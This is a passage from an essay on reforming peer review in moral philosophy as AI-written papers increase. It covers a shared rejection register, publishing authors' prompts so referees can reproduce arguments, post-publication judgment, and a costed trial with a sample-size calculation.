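A submission limit at one journal doesn't stop an author from trying another. Readers can't tell whether a published paper was accepted by the first journal it was sent to or only after four others had rejected it, although a paper accepted the first time is far more likely to contain an insight. Readers could tell if journals recorded every submission and decision in a shared register and made a paper's entry public once the paper was published.

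Such a register would also show how many papers each author had under review. Journals could use it to catch simultaneous submissions, and researchers could use it to measure how often two journals reach the same verdict on a paper.

A register of rejections would have drawbacks. "The Extended Mind" would have carried a record of several rejections, and some readers would have skipped it because of them. Referees who could see the record might follow earlier referees, so editors should withhold it until the new reports are in. An author could escape a bad record by changing a paper's title and having a model rewrite every sentence, and software would struggle to match the two versions. The register would also need to record the reasons for each rejection, because a rejection for lack of space should count for less than one for a failed argument.

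Arvan and colleagues also argue that journals waste referees' work. When an author submits a rejected paper to a new journal, the editor normally ignores the earlier referees' reports. If the new journal received those reports with the paper, the paper would accumulate more opinions without extra work for anyone. But the author would lose the fresh start that makes varied refereeing valuable to people with unfashionable ideas.

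### Publishing the prompts

In Goldstein's case, readers know roughly what he did and what Claude did, but not who thought of which argument. Loi proposes a journal, or a section of one, where authors would publish the prompts they used, representative exchanges with the model, and an account of how the paper developed. It would stay outside the usual competition for prestige, at least at first, so authors would have less reason to hide a model's contribution.

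Two referees would then do different jobs. One reads only the paper and judges it as philosophy. The other gives the author's prompts to a similar model and checks whether it produces much the same argument, even if the wording differs. The paper passes if its key insights and structure reappear and editing can explain the remaining differences. It fails if a major insight is missing, since the author has presumably left something out. Loi expects a basic check to take about an hour and a full one between five and nine hours. He wrote his article with heavy AI assistance and documented the process at great length as a demonstration.

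Suppose an author asks a model for arguments about the doctor and her one dose of a drug, and honestly reports that the nurse came up in one of fifty attempts. The second referee runs the same prompt three times and never sees the nurse, so the paper seems to fail. A model's rarest ideas, which may include its best ones, are the most likely to fail this test. Full logs would confirm the author's report, and Loi lets the referee ask for them, but someone would have to read them. Companies also retire their models, so a referee may be unable to repeat the process a year later.

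Reproducing an argument from its prompt can show a good deal about where the argument came from, but not whether it is any good, since a prompt that reliably produces pastiche would also pass. The first referee still has the usual difficulty of judging the argument's quality.

### Judging papers after publication

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) propose letting authors post papers whenever they think the work is ready. Journals would later select the best of these papers, using referees only for that selection. Heesen and Bright argue that review before publication takes an enormous amount of researchers' time, and that nobody has shown it to be good at sorting papers by merit. They add that almost every paper eventually gets published somewhere, so publication alone is weak evidence of merit.

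This proposal is appealing for moral philosophy because most serious criticism there already comes after publication. Arvan and colleagues would let anyone review any paper, and the site would show the average score from recognised experts beside the average from everybody. A large gap between the two would suggest to readers either that a mob was rating the paper or that the experts shared a blind spot. They suggest trying the system in one subfield for at least six months, then checking over several years whether highly rated papers had more influence.

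*Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) replies that Heesen and Bright ignore the cost of changing systems, the protection against bias that review before publication may offer, and the harm from publishing many more papers. Heesen and Bright concede that journalists and policymakers use peer review as a guarantee. They doubt it is a good one and suggest that journals could replace it by selecting papers after publication, but they admit that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

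Language models make the objection about numbers much stronger. Suppose authors write 100 papers a year and send each to three journals, and each journal gets two reports on it. That makes 600 reports, or six per paper if all are public. If we add the 1,900 AI-written papers from the earlier example, the same 600 reports come to 0.3 per paper, and most papers have none. Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of open review in practice is anecdotal. It includes a theory of everything by a physicist without an academic job and a 500-page proof by a famous mathematician, both of which were unusually hard to ignore. A model can also write reviews, so anyone could give their own paper fifty favourable ones unless the site checked who its reviewers were.

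Judgment after publication would work better as a second stage. Editors could still choose papers, perhaps with sponsors and structured forms, but mark each accepted paper as provisional. A year or two later, they could publish a short assessment of the objections it has received.

### A trial

None of these reforms would show whether referees can recognise an insight in AI-written moral philosophy. A trial could come close to showing this, but it would be expensive.

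Researchers would choose 95 topics in moral philosophy and obtain one human paper and one AI-written paper on each, of similar length. They would record how people had contributed to the AI-written papers, including how many drafts they had discarded. Some entries to Goodsell and Thornley's competition might be suitable, since entrants must describe their methods. It would be harder to make sure that people had written the human papers. Drafts from before late 2022 would be safe, but many of them stayed unpublished because they weren't good, so it might be better to commission new papers and watch the drafts develop.

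Each panel would also receive 60 controls. Forty would come from paired arguments, with one panel reading the argument intact and the other reading it with the crucial step damaged. The intact versions could include little-known papers that specialists admire. The other 20 would be deliberate pastiches.

Two panels with no members in common would each judge every paper. On each panel, two referees would fill in the structured form and an editor would decide. Referees would know that some papers were AI-written or controls, but not which, and would guess the source only after giving their verdict. The researchers would publish their criteria and planned analysis beforehand, so that nobody could redefine success afterwards.

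The editors would have no quota and would accept any paper worth publishing after minor revisions. With acceptance rates as low as those at *Ethics*, the trial would be impractical, because telling a 2 per cent rate from a 1 per cent rate would take about 2,300 papers in each group.

Telling 50 per cent from 30 per cent takes far fewer. For two acceptance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of papers needed in each group is roughly

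*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive, finding a difference where there is none, to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.5 and 0.3, *n* is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or just over 90. A common variant of the formula gives 93, and 95 allows for a couple of withdrawals. If the rates were 0.5 and 0.4, each group would need about 385 papers.

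The formula assumes one verdict per paper. With two verdicts on each paper, each group would need about 62 papers if the panels agreed about as well as the NeurIPS committees. Keeping 95 per group would make it possible to detect a difference somewhat smaller than 20 points.

The 40 paired arguments would be enough to detect a difference if referees accepted 50 per cent of the intact versions and 20 per cent of the damaged ones. If they accepted 30 per cent of the damaged versions instead, the trial would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

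After a year, new specialists would reassess 60 papers, 15 accepted and 15 rejected from each of the human and AI-written groups, without knowing the source or the verdict. They would spend about two days on each paper and consider any objections readers had posted in the meantime. Their main task would be to judge whether the paper's new reason had withstood scrutiny. If it had in 12 of the 15 accepted human papers but only 5 of the 15 accepted AI-written ones, acceptance would be weaker evidence of insight in an AI-written paper than in a human one. Smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

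There are no good figures for how long philosophers spend on a report, so the table is based on assumed times of five hours for a report with a restatement and 15 hours for a reassessment.

| | Papers per panel | Reports or readings in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-written papers | 190 | 760 | 3,800 |
| Controls | 60 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Reassessment by two specialists | 60 (one group) | 120 | 1,800 |
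| Total | | 1,120 | 6,800 |

The work in the table would take one person about four years full-time, not counting the editors' time or the cost of writing the papers. If 200 referees shared the work in the first two rows, each would spend 25 hours on five reports. Paying everyone in the table $50 an hour would cost $340,000.

A group of journals could start with the controls alone, which need only 1,200 hours. If referees accepted the damaged arguments about as often as the intact ones, there would be little point in doing the rest.
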